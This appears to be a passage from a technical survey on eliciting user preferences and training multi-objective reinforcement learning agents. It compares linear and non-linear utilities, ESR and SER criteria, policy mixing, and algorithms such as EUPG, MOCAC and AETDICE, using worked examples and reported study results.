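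In the human study, ten people taught a robot arm to play a form of mini-golf. Each person first gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot had no information about the scores or the targets' locations, and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. Each person answered 50 questions in shuffled order: 15 chosen for a GP, 15 chosen for a linear model, 15 random ones for another GP, and five random ones to test all three. Each person then rated the shot that each model ranked highest, on a scale from 1 to 9.

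| Model | Correct predictions | Average rating of best shot |
|---|---|---|
| GP, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Linear, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |
| GP, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |

The GP with chosen questions was significantly better than the other two models on both measures. But there were only 50 test answers in total, so its lead in prediction was 37 correct answers against 31.

The result shows that a linear model can fail badly with real people, but the task made that failure almost inevitable. A linear function of speed and angle is always highest at an extreme, such as the hardest shot to the far left, so it can't favour a target in the middle. In this game a faster shot isn't always better, whereas the commuter always prefers more speed and more comfort. Bıyık and colleagues point out that a linear model could represent the scores if its features were the distances to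 each target. The participants also made up their scores for the game, so the study is weak evidence of how people trade off things they care about.

### Evidence from organ allocation and consumer choice

A study of heart transplants, in which a higher score is better on every objective, matches the commuter's problem more closely. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare the overall results of two allocation policies. Each policy had six scores: life years gained per donor heart, survival on the waiting list, the transplant rate, the transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups, and the distance hearts travel (with the sign reversed).

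The 26 participants came from academic communities. They answered an average of about 40 questions each, which the system used to find a set of weights, and then ten random questions to test those weights. The weights predicted 75.8% of the test answers, or 80.0% after the team removed the 12 answers of "too close to call". Also counting a prediction as correct when the rejected option scored no more than 0.1 above the chosen one raises the 80.0% to 93.6%. So most of the wrong predictions were on pairs with similar scores, as one would expect if people were just making errors, though mild curvature could produce the same pattern.

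Zilberstein and colleagues compared the weights with language models that were given the answers of 13 participants who had also explained their choices in writing. The weights predicted 82.3% of these people's test answers, and the best language model predicted 79.2%, a difference of about four answers in 130. They take this as support for a linear utility. The result is good evidence that the weights are useful but weak evidence that people's utilities are linear, because a language model may predict badly for reasons unrelated to curvature, and the comparison doesn't include a numerical model with curved trade-offs, such as a GP.

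The questions themselves are also badly suited to finding curvature. The system scales each objective from 0 to 1 and uses only profiles whose squared scores add up to 1. With two objectives, these profiles lie on a quarter of a circle. The midpoint of any two of them is inside the circle, so the system can never ask a midpoint question. On the circle we also have

speed × comfort = ((speed + comfort)² − 1) / 2,

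so the product goes up whenever the sum does. A commuter whose utility is speed times comfort would therefore answer every such question exactly like one who gives both objectives equal weight. The same is true with six objectives for someone whose utility is the sum of the products of every pair of scores. However accurate the weights are on these profiles, the answers can't rule out utilities of this kind.

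On the other hand, these profiles never include an option that is better on every objective, so easy questions didn't inflate the model's accuracy. If people are as inconsistent here as they are with gambles, repeating 75–85% of their choices, even a perfect model could predict at most 85–92% of their answers. The model's accuracy was fairly close to that limit, which leaves some room for a better model than the weights, but not much.

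Studies of kidney allocation instead ask people which of two patients should receive a kidney. For *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Borg and colleagues, 2020), people compared patient profiles that had only two possible ages. A straight line fits any two points, so the answers can't show whether the importance of a year of age changes with age. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) explains that this work gave each profile its own score and pooled the answers of all respondents. Scoring each profile separately avoids assuming linearity, but because the answers were pooled, the scores don't describe any particular person. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), each participant's interview included three comparisons between patients, too few for any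 of the tests above.

Consumer researchers usually start by assuming that utility is linear. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) note in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* that marketing researchers often describe a product's value as a weighted sum of its attributes and use comparisons to find the weights. The travel choices that Benavoli and Azzimonti analysed are more useful evidence on whether utility is linear, because a non-linear model predicted them better than a linear one. But that result is for a group of travellers and doesn't show how non-linear any one person's utility is.

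### The case for a linear model

A linear model may be the better choice even for a user whose utility is somewhat curved, mainly because it needs few answers. With six objectives there are only five independent weights to learn, and Zilberstein and colleagues needed about 40 questions to find them to their chosen precision. Participants may also give up on a longer questionnaire, and those who gave up did so after about eight questions on average. If the weights are positive, the linear model also satisfies the assumption that more is better, without virtual comparisons or constraints on slopes.

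Linear models also have strong learning guarantees. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) show in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* that if the user makes no errors and the questions are random, the number of comparisons needed to predict new answers with a given accuracy grows only in proportion to the number of objectives. If the user makes errors and most questions are near ties, the number can grow exponentially as the required accuracy increases, because each answer is almost a coin toss.

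Random questions may never test some of the trade-offs, so finding the weights themselves can be impossible even if the answers contain no errors. But Ge and colleagues prove that a system can find the weights efficiently if it chooses its own questions, even when some answers contain errors. Wei and colleagues prove that their method shrinks the range of possible weights by at least a constant factor in each round of questions if the answers are error-free. They extend the result to curved utilities of a single quantity.

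The theory is much less encouraging for several objectives when nothing is assumed about the utility's shape. Zilberstein and colleagues consider two people whose utilities can be any functions that never fall as an objective rises. They prove that finding the option with the highest total utility can require information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. This is a good reason to assume some structure, but not necessarily linearity. A GP with a smooth kernel also assumes structure, and the proof relies on utilities that jump from 0 to 1.

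The guarantees for linear models also hold only if the user's utility is linear. If it isn't, even precisely estimated weights may describe her preferences badly.

Weighted sums often predict well even when they are wrong. In his classic paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes found that "improper" models, whose weights are not the best-fitting ones and might all be equal, often predicted outcomes such as students' later grades better than expert judges did. A weighted sum is a good approximation when more of each factor either consistently raises or consistently lowers the outcome, and the exact weights often matter little.

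For example, if the commuter's utility is speed times comfort, the sum of the two explains 6/7 of the variance in her utility across random options and ranks 11 out of 12 random pairs correctly. Among pairs where one option is faster and the other more comfortable, it still ranks 5 out of 6 correctly.

### When good predictions lead to the wrong choice

A model can predict most comparisons correctly and still recommend the wrong policy, because the recommendation depends only on the best few options. Suppose the car has three policies, with speed and comfort of (1, 0.05), (0.05, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). If utility is speed times comfort, the balanced policy has a utility of 0.25 and the other two have 0.05. But a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1 always gives the balanced policy 0.5 and the other two an average of 0.525, so at least one of them scores higher. The weighted sum that ranks 11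 out of 12 random pairs correctly would therefore recommend a policy with one fifth of the balanced policy's utility.

This is most likely when the candidates are all on the Pareto front. Many random pairs are easy to judge because one option is better on everything, which never happens between two options on the front. On the front, a weighted sum is especially unreliable for balanced options that lie on or below the straight line between two extremes.

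The same problem may have occurred in the golf study. The linear model and the GP with random questions both predicted 62% of the test answers, but participants rated the GP's best shot 5.1 on average and the linear model's only 3.4. With ten participants, part of that gap could be chance, but one would expect such a gap if some people's favourite targets are in the middle, because a linear model never places its best shot there.

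A system that has fitted both the linear and the flexible model can therefore ask the user to compare their recommendations. If both models recommend the same policy, any curvature in her utility makes no difference to this choice. If they recommend different policies and she repeatedly prefers the flexible model's, the linear model is giving her worse recommendations, even if it predicts her other answers just as well.

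## What is lost by using a linear utility to choose a policy

When a linear and a flexible model recommend different policies, the commuter may lose a lot by following the linear one. How much she loses depends on her utility, on the policies available, and on whether the car may mix them. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits for Any Utility Function*, Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues give a small problem in which every linear utility leads to the wrong choice.

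### Five options

An agent chooses repeatedly among five options, each of which returns slightly random amounts of two objectives. We can treat the objectives as speed and comfort. The user's utility is 6.25 × speed × comfort, where the factor of 6.25 only scales the best option's utility to 1.

| Average speed and comfort | Utility | Weighted sum, with weight w on speed and 1 − w on comfort |
|---|---|---|
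| (0, 0.8) | 0 | 0.8 − 0.8w |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.5625 | 0.9 − 0.8w |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 1 | 0.4 |
| (0.8, 0) | 0 | 0.8w |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.5625 | 0.1 + 0.8w |

The two options with a zero can be ruled out, because (0.1, 0.9) beats one of them on both objectives and (0.9, 0.1) beats the other. Of the remaining three, the user likes the balanced option, (0.4, 0.4), best.

As in the earlier example with three policies, no weights make the balanced option the best choice. Its weighted sum is always 0.4, while the better of the two extremes gets at least 0.5. Maximizing a linear utility therefore gives (0.1, 0.9) if w is below 0.5 and (0.9, 0.1) if it is above. Either way, the user gets 0.5625 instead of 1, a loss of 0.4375.

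Asking her more questions would not help, since the answers would only make the weights more precise. When Roijers and colleagues ran an older algorithm that assumes a linear utility, its total loss never began to level off, while the loss of their new Gaussian process algorithm did.

### Why a weighted sum misses the balanced option

On a graph with speed on the horizontal axis and comfort on the vertical axis, the option (0.1, 0.9) is at the top left and (0.9, 0.1) is at the bottom right. The straight line between them passes through (0.5, 0.5). The balanced option lies below this line but is still on the Pareto front, so the front dips inward there.

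Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. The best option for those weights is the last one the line touches as it moves up and to the right. At any slope, this option is at one end of the dent, because a straight line passes the options inside the dent before it has passed both ends. Points with the same product of speed and comfort lie on a curve that bends towards the origin, so the last option it touches can be inside the dent. The curve through (0.4, 0.4) passes well above both extremes. At a speed of 0.1, for example, the comfort on this curve is 1.6.

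The same argument works with any number of objectives. Suppose that some average of other options is at least as good as option x on every objective and better on at least one. With positive weights, that average has a higher weighted sum than x. Its weighted sum is also the average of the weighted sums of the options in it, so at least one of those options must score higher than x. With three objectives, the straight line becomes a flat triangle joining three options, and maximizing a weighted sum with positive weights never selects an option beneath it. Conversely, if no average of other options beats x in this way, some positive weights make x best or tied for best.

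A dent in the Pareto front can be shallow. *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (Röpke, 2026) compares ways to control a traffic signal, including one with a delay of 10 minutes per vehicle and a safety score of 9, one with 8 minutes and a score of 7, and one with 9 minutes and a score of 7.5. All three are on the Pareto front. Using the first two equally often would average 9 minutes and a score of 8, so no weights in a linear utility select the third. At the same delay, the third is only half a point of safety below that average.

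The loss from using a linear utility therefore depends on the options as well as on the user. Suppose we replace the balanced option with (c, c). The user prefers it to both extremes if c is above 0.3, but a weighted sum can select it only if c is at least 0.5. As c rises from 0.3 towards 0.5, the loss grows from zero to almost 1. Just below 0.5, the linear choice gives her 36% of the utility she could have had. If c is 0.6, any weight on speed between 0.375 and 0.625 selects the balanced option, so a linear model with roughly equal weights loses her no utility, even though her trade-offs are as non-linear as before.

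### Mixing the extremes

A defender of linear utilities can reply that the dent exists only because the agent has to settle on one option. Suppose that the car may randomise and that SER is the right criterion, so the commuter's utility depends on her average speed and comfort over many drives. If the car tosses a fair coin each morning to choose between (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), with a utility of 6.25 × 0.25 = 1.5625. This is better than any single option. An uneven mixture also beats the balanced option as long as each extreme gets more than one drive in eight.

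Linear utilities are enough to find both policies, because any weight on speed below 0.5 leads to one and any weight above 0.5 leads to the other. Together they form a *convex coverage set*, which Hayes and colleagues define as a set that contains a best policy for every possible choice of weights. An agent can build such a set by training on one weighted sum after another.

Mixtures of these policies reach the whole Pareto front, for the following reasons:

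1. The value vector of a mixture is the average of its members' value vectors, weighted by how often the agent uses each one. With two objectives and finitely many policies to mix, the achievable value vectors therefore fill a polygon without dents.
2. A point in the interior of the polygon can't be on the Pareto front, because the agent could still improve on both objectives. The front therefore consists of corners and edges.
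3. Every point on an edge is a mixture of the two corners at its ends.
4. Each corner on the front is the best policy for some weights, so training on linear utilities can find it.

In *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, Luo and Pappas (2026) prove the general version for agents that minimise their average costs per step in a problem with finitely many states and actions. The front is then a surface made of flat pieces. Each corner is a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. If the user's utility rises whenever any objective improves, her best policy mixes no more deterministic policies than there are objectives. The commuter would need at most two. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) shows the same geometry for problems that discount later rewards.

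Luo and Pappas also show that policies at neighbouring corners differ in only one state. The agent can therefore compromise between two neighbouring policies by randomising in that state alone. For example, a car might choose at random between two ways of taking one junction.

Mixing can also help when the objectives are the interests of different people. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) studies a fairness measure that sorts the objectives from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight. The paper shows that policies that are fair under such measures remain in the convex coverage set, and that randomising can make a policy fairer. The five options illustrate how these findings are connected. With weights of 0.7 on the lower objective and 0.3 on the higher, the balanced option scores 0.40 and each extreme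 0.34, so linear training misses the fairest single option. However, the even mixture scores 0.50, more than any single option.

### Training on linear utilities and choosing with a non-linear one

Linear utilities are enough to train the policies in the mixture, but the agent still needs a non-linear utility to choose the mixture. With equal weights, every mixture of the two extremes has a weighted sum of 0.5, so a linear utility does not favour the even one. With any other weights, one extreme on its own is best. A system that fitted a single linear utility to the commuter's answers and followed it could easily end up with 0.5625 when 1.5625 was available.

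Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, find the same problem in general. They prove that the value vectors of policies that may randomise form a convex set, so in theory weighted sums do not prevent an agent from finding the whole Pareto front. In practice, almost all weights lead to a corner of the set. An edge is optimal only under exactly the right weights, and these make every point on it equally good, so the algorithm may return any of them.

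A system can avoid this difficulty by collecting the corners first and mixing them afterwards. The method of Zintgraf and colleagues does this, and uses the Gaussian process only to choose among mixtures of policies from a convex coverage set. It is designed so that training on linear utilities is enough, although Malerba and Mannion cite it as a reason to train agents on non-linear ones. So if users care about averages and accept mixtures, a non-linear estimate doesn't imply that the agent needs to be trained on non-linear utilities.

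*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) takes the opposing view that non-linear preferences are "fundamentally incompatible" with linear utility functions. This is right about using one linear utility to make the final choice, but too strong as an objection to training on many linear utilities, at least under SER.

There can still be practical reasons to train on a non-linear utility. A large problem may have many corners, most of them irrelevant to a particular user. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, prove that for a family of smooth non-linear utilities, each setting of the preferences has exactly one best value vector, and every point on the front is best for some setting. An agent trained on such utilities can aim directly for a compromise that a weighted sum would reach only by chance.

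### When the user does not live with the average

Under ESR, the coin toss no longer helps. Each drive is either fast and rough or slow and smooth, and both have a utility of 0.5625, so the average is the same. (With the random variation in the original problem, the average is about 0.58, because the utility function treats negative amounts as zero.) The balanced option has a utility of 1 and is the best choice, but linear training never finds it.

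This holds for every utility function. If the agent uses policy A with probability p and policy B otherwise, then

ESR of the mixture = p × (ESR of A) + (1 − p) × (ESR of B),

and an average can't be higher than the larger of the two numbers. Under ESR, choosing between policies at random at the start of each run is therefore never better than always using the best one.

Roijers and colleagues also give no credit for mixing, although they apply the utility function to average vectors. For each choice, they calculate the utility of the chosen option's own average vector, then add up these utilities to measure performance. An agent that switched between the extremes would therefore get 0.5625 each time.

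Many users are somewhere between the two criteria, because they feel the effects of several runs together but not of infinitely many. Suppose the commuter judges her average speed and comfort over N drives. If the car tosses a coin each morning, her average speed has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16/N. Speed and comfort always add up to 1 under this mixture, so the expected product is 0.25 − 0.16/N, and her expected utility is

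6.25 × (0.25 − 0.16/N) = 1.5625 − 1/N.

The car could also alternate strictly between the two extremes, which removes the luck.

| Drives she averages over | Coin toss | Strict alternation | Balanced option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 1.56 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 1.45 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.46 | 1.56 | 1 |

In this problem, two drives are enough for the mixture to overtake the balanced option. Other problems may need many more, and a system that assumes an infinite number can choose badly. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds a significant mismatch between the infinitely many trials earlier work usually assumes and the finite number an agent gets. Mertens and colleagues give the example of workers exposed to toxic substances under a monthly schedule. Some harm depends on the dose over about 90 days, or three runs of the schedule, so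 the case falls between ESR and SER.

A policy can be balanced on average without giving any one person a balanced outcome. For example, a hospital could give half its patients a harsh but effective treatment and the other half a gentle but weaker one. Its averages would look balanced, but a patient who is treated once would get one extreme or the other, whether the hospital alternated between patients or tossed a coin for each.

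The car may also be able to combine the extremes by switching between them during a drive. If driving fast for the first half and gently for the second gave (0.5, 0.5) on every trip, the utility would be 1.5625 under ESR as well. But whether the two halves add up like this depends on the road and the objectives. For example, one hard jolt may spoil the whole trip. A weighted sum also gives the agent no reason to prefer the combined drive to the better of the two extremes, so someone has to build in the switching or train the agent to value it.

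Under ESR, the value vectors also contain too little information to list the candidate policies. *Distributional multiobjective decision making*, an earlier paper by Röpke and colleagues, therefore compares the full distributions of returns. It defines a set that contains every optimal policy for risk-averse users. This set includes the policies that are best for some weights, but it generally differs from the Pareto front. So linear training can supply some candidates for a risk-averse user, but may leave out the one she would choose.

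### When mixing is unacceptable

Even if only averages matter, there may be good reasons not to mix policies. Hayes and colleagues expect patients to object to having their medicine chosen at random. They also describe a dam whose policy includes some chance of opening the gates and draining the reservoir. Nobody should consider such a policy, however good its other outcomes, because draining the reservoir would be catastrophic for the nearby town.

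Without mixing, the dents return, and the best policy under SER may be a single deterministic one that no weights select, as in the five-option problem. According to Hayes and colleagues, the agent may also need a policy that depends on what has happened so far in the run, since such policies can be better on every objective than those that depend only on the current state. A car with such a policy might drive more gently after a rough start.

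Whether a fixed rotation can replace a random mixture of policies therefore depends on why mixing is ruled out. A rotation gives the same long-run averages and may be acceptable if the objection is to chance itself, but it is no better than a coin toss if the objection is to one of the policies, as with the dam.

### When linear training is enough

In the table below, linear training means training policies on as many weighted sums as necessary, then using the estimated utility, which may be non-linear, to choose among those policies and any permitted mixtures of them. The entries for SER with linear utilities or non-linear trade-offs follow Hayes and colleagues' classification.

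A non-linear scale doesn't affect which policy is best under SER. Under ESR, it can if results vary between runs. Training with a linear utility may then miss the best policy, because weighted sums don't account for that variation.

Even where training with a linear utility is not guaranteed to find the best policy, it may still do so in a particular case.

| Criterion | Mixing allowed? | User's utility | Is linear training enough? |
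|---|---|---|---|
| SER or ESR | Either | Linear | Yes, and one policy is enough if the weights are known |
| SER | Either | Non-linear scale only | Yes, as for a linear utility |
| SER | Yes | Non-linear trade-offs | Yes, if the non-linear estimate chooses the mixture |
| SER | No | Non-linear trade-offs | Not in general, because the best policy may lie in a dent |
| ESR | Either | Non-linear scale only | Only if results don't vary between runs; otherwise not in general |
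| ESR | Either | Non-linear trade-offs | Not in general, and mixing between runs doesn't help |

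## Training an agent on a non-linear utility

When training on weighted sums can miss the best policy, as it can under ESR, the agent has to train directly on the user's non-linear utility. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can't do this without changes, because they are designed for problems where the best next action doesn't depend on the rewards the agent has already collected.

### Why the past matters

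Many of these algorithms rely on the Bellman equation. For a single objective, and without discounting, it is

V(s) = maxₐ E[r + V(s′)],

where V(s) is the highest expected total reward from state s onwards, r is the reward for taking action a, and s′ is the next state. The equation works because the total reward is a sum. Whatever the agent has already collected adds the same amount to every option, so the best action depends only on the current state.

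A linear utility keeps this property, since the agent can treat the weighted sum of each step's rewards as a single reward. A non-linear utility does not. If R⁻ is the return vector collected so far and R⁺ is the return still to come, then in general

u(R⁻ + R⁺) ≠ u(R⁻) + u(R⁺).

Suppose the commuter's drive has two halves, and her utility is the total speed times the total comfort. Traffic determines the first half, which gives a (speed, comfort) total of either (0.4, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.4), with equal chances. The car can then drive fast, which adds (0.4, 0.1), or gently, which adds (0.1, 0.4).

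| Collected in the first half | Utility so far | Final utility if fast | Final utility if gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.1) | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| (0.1, 0.4) | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The car is in the same place in both rows, but the best action is different. A policy that depends only on location averages 0.205 whatever it does, while one that also uses the first half's return gets 0.25 every time. Looking only at the second half doesn't help either, because driving fast and driving gently each have a utility of 0.04 on their own. With a linear utility that weights speed at 0.7 and comfort at 0.3, driving fast adds 0.31 and driving gently adds 0.19, so fast is better after either first half.

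### Rewarding each rise in utility

Under ESR, two changes solve the problem. The first adds the return collected so far to the state. The halfway point then becomes two states, one for each row of the table, and the agent can learn a different action for each.

The other change is to reward each step by the amount it raises the utility. If Rₜ is the return collected before step t, the reward for that step is u(Rₜ₊₁) − u(Rₜ). Over a run of T steps, these rewards add up to

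[u(R₁) − u(R₀)] + [u(R₂) − u(R₁)] + … + [u(R_T) − u(R_T₋₁)] = u(R_T) − u(R₀).

All the middle terms cancel. R₀ is zero in every run, so u(R₀) is a constant and doesn't affect which policy is best. An agent that maximises its average total reward therefore also maximises ESR, and a standard single-objective algorithm can train it. In the example, the first half earns 0.04. The second half earns 0.21 if the car balances the drive and 0.12 if it doesn't, which gives totals of 0.25 and 0.16, as in the table.

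The sum equals the final utility only if the learner does not discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the balanced drive would score 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.21 = 0.229, and early rises in utility would count too much.

Kim and colleagues use these rewards in AETDICE. They note that if the utility is linear, the rewards don't depend on what the agent has already collected, so the larger state is unnecessary. Another option is to give the whole utility as a single reward at the end of the run. The total is the same, but the agent gets no feedback along the way. This difference disappears if the utility stays at zero until the agent reaches some threshold, because there are no earlier increases to reward.

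This remedy enlarges the state by one number for each objective. Peng, Tian and Fain derive a version of the Bellman equation that includes the time and the reward collected so far. They use it in an algorithm that finds an approximately optimal policy in a manageable time if the utility is smooth and the number of objectives is fixed.

### Why SER needs the whole policy

Under SER, the utility applies to an average over many runs, so the value of an action also depends on what the agent does in the other runs. For example, the fast policy is at (0.9, 0.2), the gentle one is at (0.3, 0.8), and the utility is again speed times comfort. If the car drives fast on 20% of days, it averages (0.42, 0.68), and a few more fast days would raise the utility. If it drives fast on 60% of days, it averages (0.66, 0.44), and a few more would lower the utility. The best share is about 42%, where both averages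 are 0.55, and no fixed reward for a fast drive could lead the car to that share.

One solution is to improve the policy in small steps. For a small change, the utility behaves like a weighted sum whose weights are its current slopes. With 20% fast days, the weights are 0.68 on speed and 0.42 on comfort. The algorithm takes a step with those weights, calculates the new averages and updates the weights. Agarwal, Aggarwal and Lan (2022) use this approach, with a separate estimate of future returns for each objective.

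Another solution is to optimize how often the agent takes each action in each state, and then derive the policy from these frequencies. The value vector is a sum of rewards weighted by the frequencies, so it is linear in them, and the constraints on the frequencies are linear too. If the utility is concave, the problem is therefore convex, and a search can't get stuck at an inferior solution. Speed times comfort is not concave, but under SER the algorithm can maximize its logarithm, log(speed) + log(comfort), which is concave and has the same best policy.

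### Methods for training on a chosen utility

Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2018), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return*, introduced expected utility policy gradient (EUPG), to their knowledge the first learning method for ESR. In a policy gradient method, a neural network gives the probability of each action. After each run, the algorithm makes the actions it took more or less likely, depending on the return that followed. EUPG uses the utility of the whole run instead of the future return alone, and gives the network the return collected so far as an input. It minimises

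L = −Σₜ u(R⁻ + R⁺) log π(a | s, R⁻, t),

where π is the probability of the action taken at step t.

In one example, a cook has a limited time to catch fish at a river and gather wood in a forest. Grilling each fish takes two pieces of wood, and the utility is the number of fish the cook can grill. With five steps left and two fish in hand, the cook should leave the river at once, since the walk takes one step and gathering four pieces of wood takes at least four. With no fish, the cook should keep fishing for another step or two.

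Roijers and colleagues tested EUPG with each of its two changes removed, averaging 16 runs of each version. In the fishing problem, agents did much better when their network received the return collected so far. In a randomly generated problem with 100 states and four objectives, that input made little difference to the final result, but including past rewards in the utility was essential.

EUPG learns only at the end of a run, and it gives every action in the run the same credit. In 2023, Reymond and colleagues introduced multi-objective categorical actor-critic (MOCAC), which adds a critic, a second network that estimates how the rest of the run will go, so that the agent can learn during the run. *Deep Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Utility-Based Infrastructural Maintenance Optimization* (2024) explains that the critic can't just estimate the average future return, because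 applying the utility to that average would optimise SER.

MOCAC's critic instead estimates the probability of each point on a grid of possible future returns. If zᵢ is a grid point with probability pᵢ, the expected utility is

Σᵢ pᵢ u(R⁻ + zᵢ).

With 21 levels per objective, the grid has 441 points for two objectives and about 86 million for six.

*Multi-Objective Utility Actor Critic with Utility Critic for Nonlinear Utility Function* (Peng, Pauwels and Baier, 2025) replaces the grid with a single number, the final utility, which a critic estimates directly from the state and the return collected so far. The paper's algorithm, MOUAC, judges an action by averaging the critic's estimates at all later points in the run and subtracting the critic's estimate for the point before the action.

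In a version of the fishing problem, MOUAC reached an average utility of 1.4. MOCAC reached about 1.3 in the same tests, but 1.4 in its original paper, so MOUAC's main advantage here is that it has fewer settings to tune. In another problem, the agent moved along two parallel rails, each giving rewards for a different objective, and the utility depended on the smaller total. MOUAC did best. MOCAC improved quickly, then stopped improving and finished below EUPG.

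One can apply a different utility function to a distribution of returns, which is an advantage over a single estimate of utility. *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2026) presents MO-CDQN, a method that learns such a distribution for each action and can learn from experience that another policy collected. On several standard test problems, it found better policies than EUPG and MOCAC with half as many training steps.

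Because the method can use other policies' experience, agents with different utilities can also learn from one another. Chouaki and colleagues trained five learners together for 500,000 steps and gave each competing method 100,000 steps per utility. The shared version did best on nine of ten utilities. It scored 24.6 when the utility was the product of three objectives in a small four-room world, compared with 10.1 for a single MO-CDQN learner and about 0.6 for EUPG and MOCAC. The method needs a grid that grows exponentially with the number of objectives, and it can't directly handle continuous actions such as a steering angle.

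The experiments are better evidence for the method than the convergence theorem. According to the theorem, the difference in expected utility between two estimates after an update is at most a multiple of what it was before. This can't always hold if the utility is speed times comfort. Future returns of (1, 0) and (0, 0) both have a utility of zero, so the difference before the update is zero, and so is any multiple of it. After a step that adds (0, 1), the first has a positive utility and the second still has a utility of zero.

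An agent that can simulate what might happen before it acts can also use planning methods. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a tree search that scores each simulated run by the utility of its past and future returns combined.

### Both criteria, from stored data

AETDICE can optimise either ESR or SER, or a mixture of the two, and it learns from a fixed set of recorded runs. This would suit a self-driving car, since trying out bad policies on the road is dangerous. Its objective has the form

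g(E[f(R)]),

where R is the return vector of a run, f applies to each run, and g applies to the average. With a non-linear f and a linear g, this is ESR. If f leaves the return unchanged and g is non-linear, it is SER.

The method combines the two ideas above. It adds the return collected so far to the state and rewards each step by the change in f. It then optimizes the frequencies of states and actions, with a penalty for moving too far from those in the recorded data. The function f can have almost any smooth shape, but g must be concave.

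Kim and colleagues trained a simulated taxi to serve two groups of passengers. The ESR policy served both groups in every run. The SER policy served only one group in each run, chosen at random, so service was balanced only on average across runs. In one case, after the taxi had served the first group three times, the ESR policy switched to the second group, while the SER policy kept serving the first.

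In another test, a simulated walking robot had to cover as much distance as possible for the energy it used. When the utility put most of the weight on saving energy, the robot walked in a crouch and fell in 21.3% of runs. Adding a term for staying upright reduced this to 1.7%. The improvement came from adding something important that the researchers had left out of the utility function, rather than from a better learning algorithm.

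The main limitation is that the recordings need to cover each situation in combination with the different returns that the agent might have collected by then. If the car has no recordings of a certain junction after a rough start, it can't learn how to drive there in that case. Adding objectives increases the number of combinations.

### Malerba and Mannion's experiment

The methods above mostly train a separate policy for each utility. In 2021, Malerba and Mannion had already tried to train one agent on many non-linear utilities. Their agents moved around an 8 by 8 grid with three red, three green and two yellow items near the centre. A second, scripted agent also collected red items. A run ended after 30 steps, or earlier if no remaining item could raise the utility.

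There were six objectives: the time taken, collisions with the wall, the number of items of each colour collected, and the number of red items that the other agent took. Malerba and Mannion used four families of utility functions:

- **Linear:** a weighted sum of the objectives.
- **Threshold:** an objective counts only once it reaches a set amount.
- **Dual threshold:** an objective stops counting beyond a set amount.
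- **Target:** the utility rises as all the objectives increase together in the proportions of a chosen target.

At the start of each training run, the agent received a new utility function from its family of functions, described by a short list of numbers such as weights and thresholds. The reward for each step was the change in utility. Malerba and Mannion used four sizes of neural network, each with and without the collected return as an input, and trained six agents in each setting.

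The first test used linear utilities. With the largest network and without the extra input, the linear-trained agents scored 24.3 on average and the threshold-trained agents scored 13.9. The gap was much smaller with the smallest network, at 12.8 to 8.5. The threshold family includes every linear utility, but the threshold agents would rarely have trained on one. A threshold of 0 or 1 has no effect when counting whole items, so if all thresholds from 0 to 3 were equally likely, about 1 in 16 of their training utilities were linear. Training on a wider family of utilities therefore doesn't guarantee good performance on the simpler ones within it.

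For the next test, Malerba and Mannion used a single fixed layout of items and pooled the results of all the agents. They found the outcomes that no other outcome beat, then counted how often each type of agent reached one of them and how often it was the right outcome for the utility function in use.

| | Linear, medium | Dual threshold, medium | Linear, largest | Dual threshold, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
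| Runs that reached an unbeaten outcome | 13.5% | 30.6% | 18.0% | 28.0% |
| Share of these that were the right one | 62.4% | 38.7% | 64.2% | 33.4% |
| Runs that reached the right one (approximate) | 8% | 12% | 12% | 9% |

The last row multiplies the two rows above it. With the medium network, the dual threshold agents reached unbeaten outcomes more than twice as often as the linear agents but were less likely to choose the right one. Their product was still slightly higher. With the largest network, the linear agents had the higher product.

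Part of the gain comes from the game's rules, because linear agents have to collect every item of a colour they like before the run can end. Dual threshold agents can stop after one or two, so they have more ways to finish with an outcome that no other outcome beats. Under the measure, more items are also always better, although many of the utilities had negative weights for some colours. An agent that has to avoid green items may take a longer route, which can count as a worse outcome even if that route is right for the agent's utility.

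Non-linear utilities made training harder. Larger networks consistently helped the linear agents, but the dual threshold and target agents often got stuck with poor policies. With the largest network, the dual threshold agents' average utility was 4.4, with a standard error of 4.6. The theory requires the collected return as an input for non-linear utilities. Adding it raised the threshold agents' average utility from 4.9 to 9.0 with the smallest network but slightly lowered it, from 12.9 to 11.6, with the largest. Malerba and Mannion suggest that the larger networks could infer most of the information about the collected return from the items missing from the grid.

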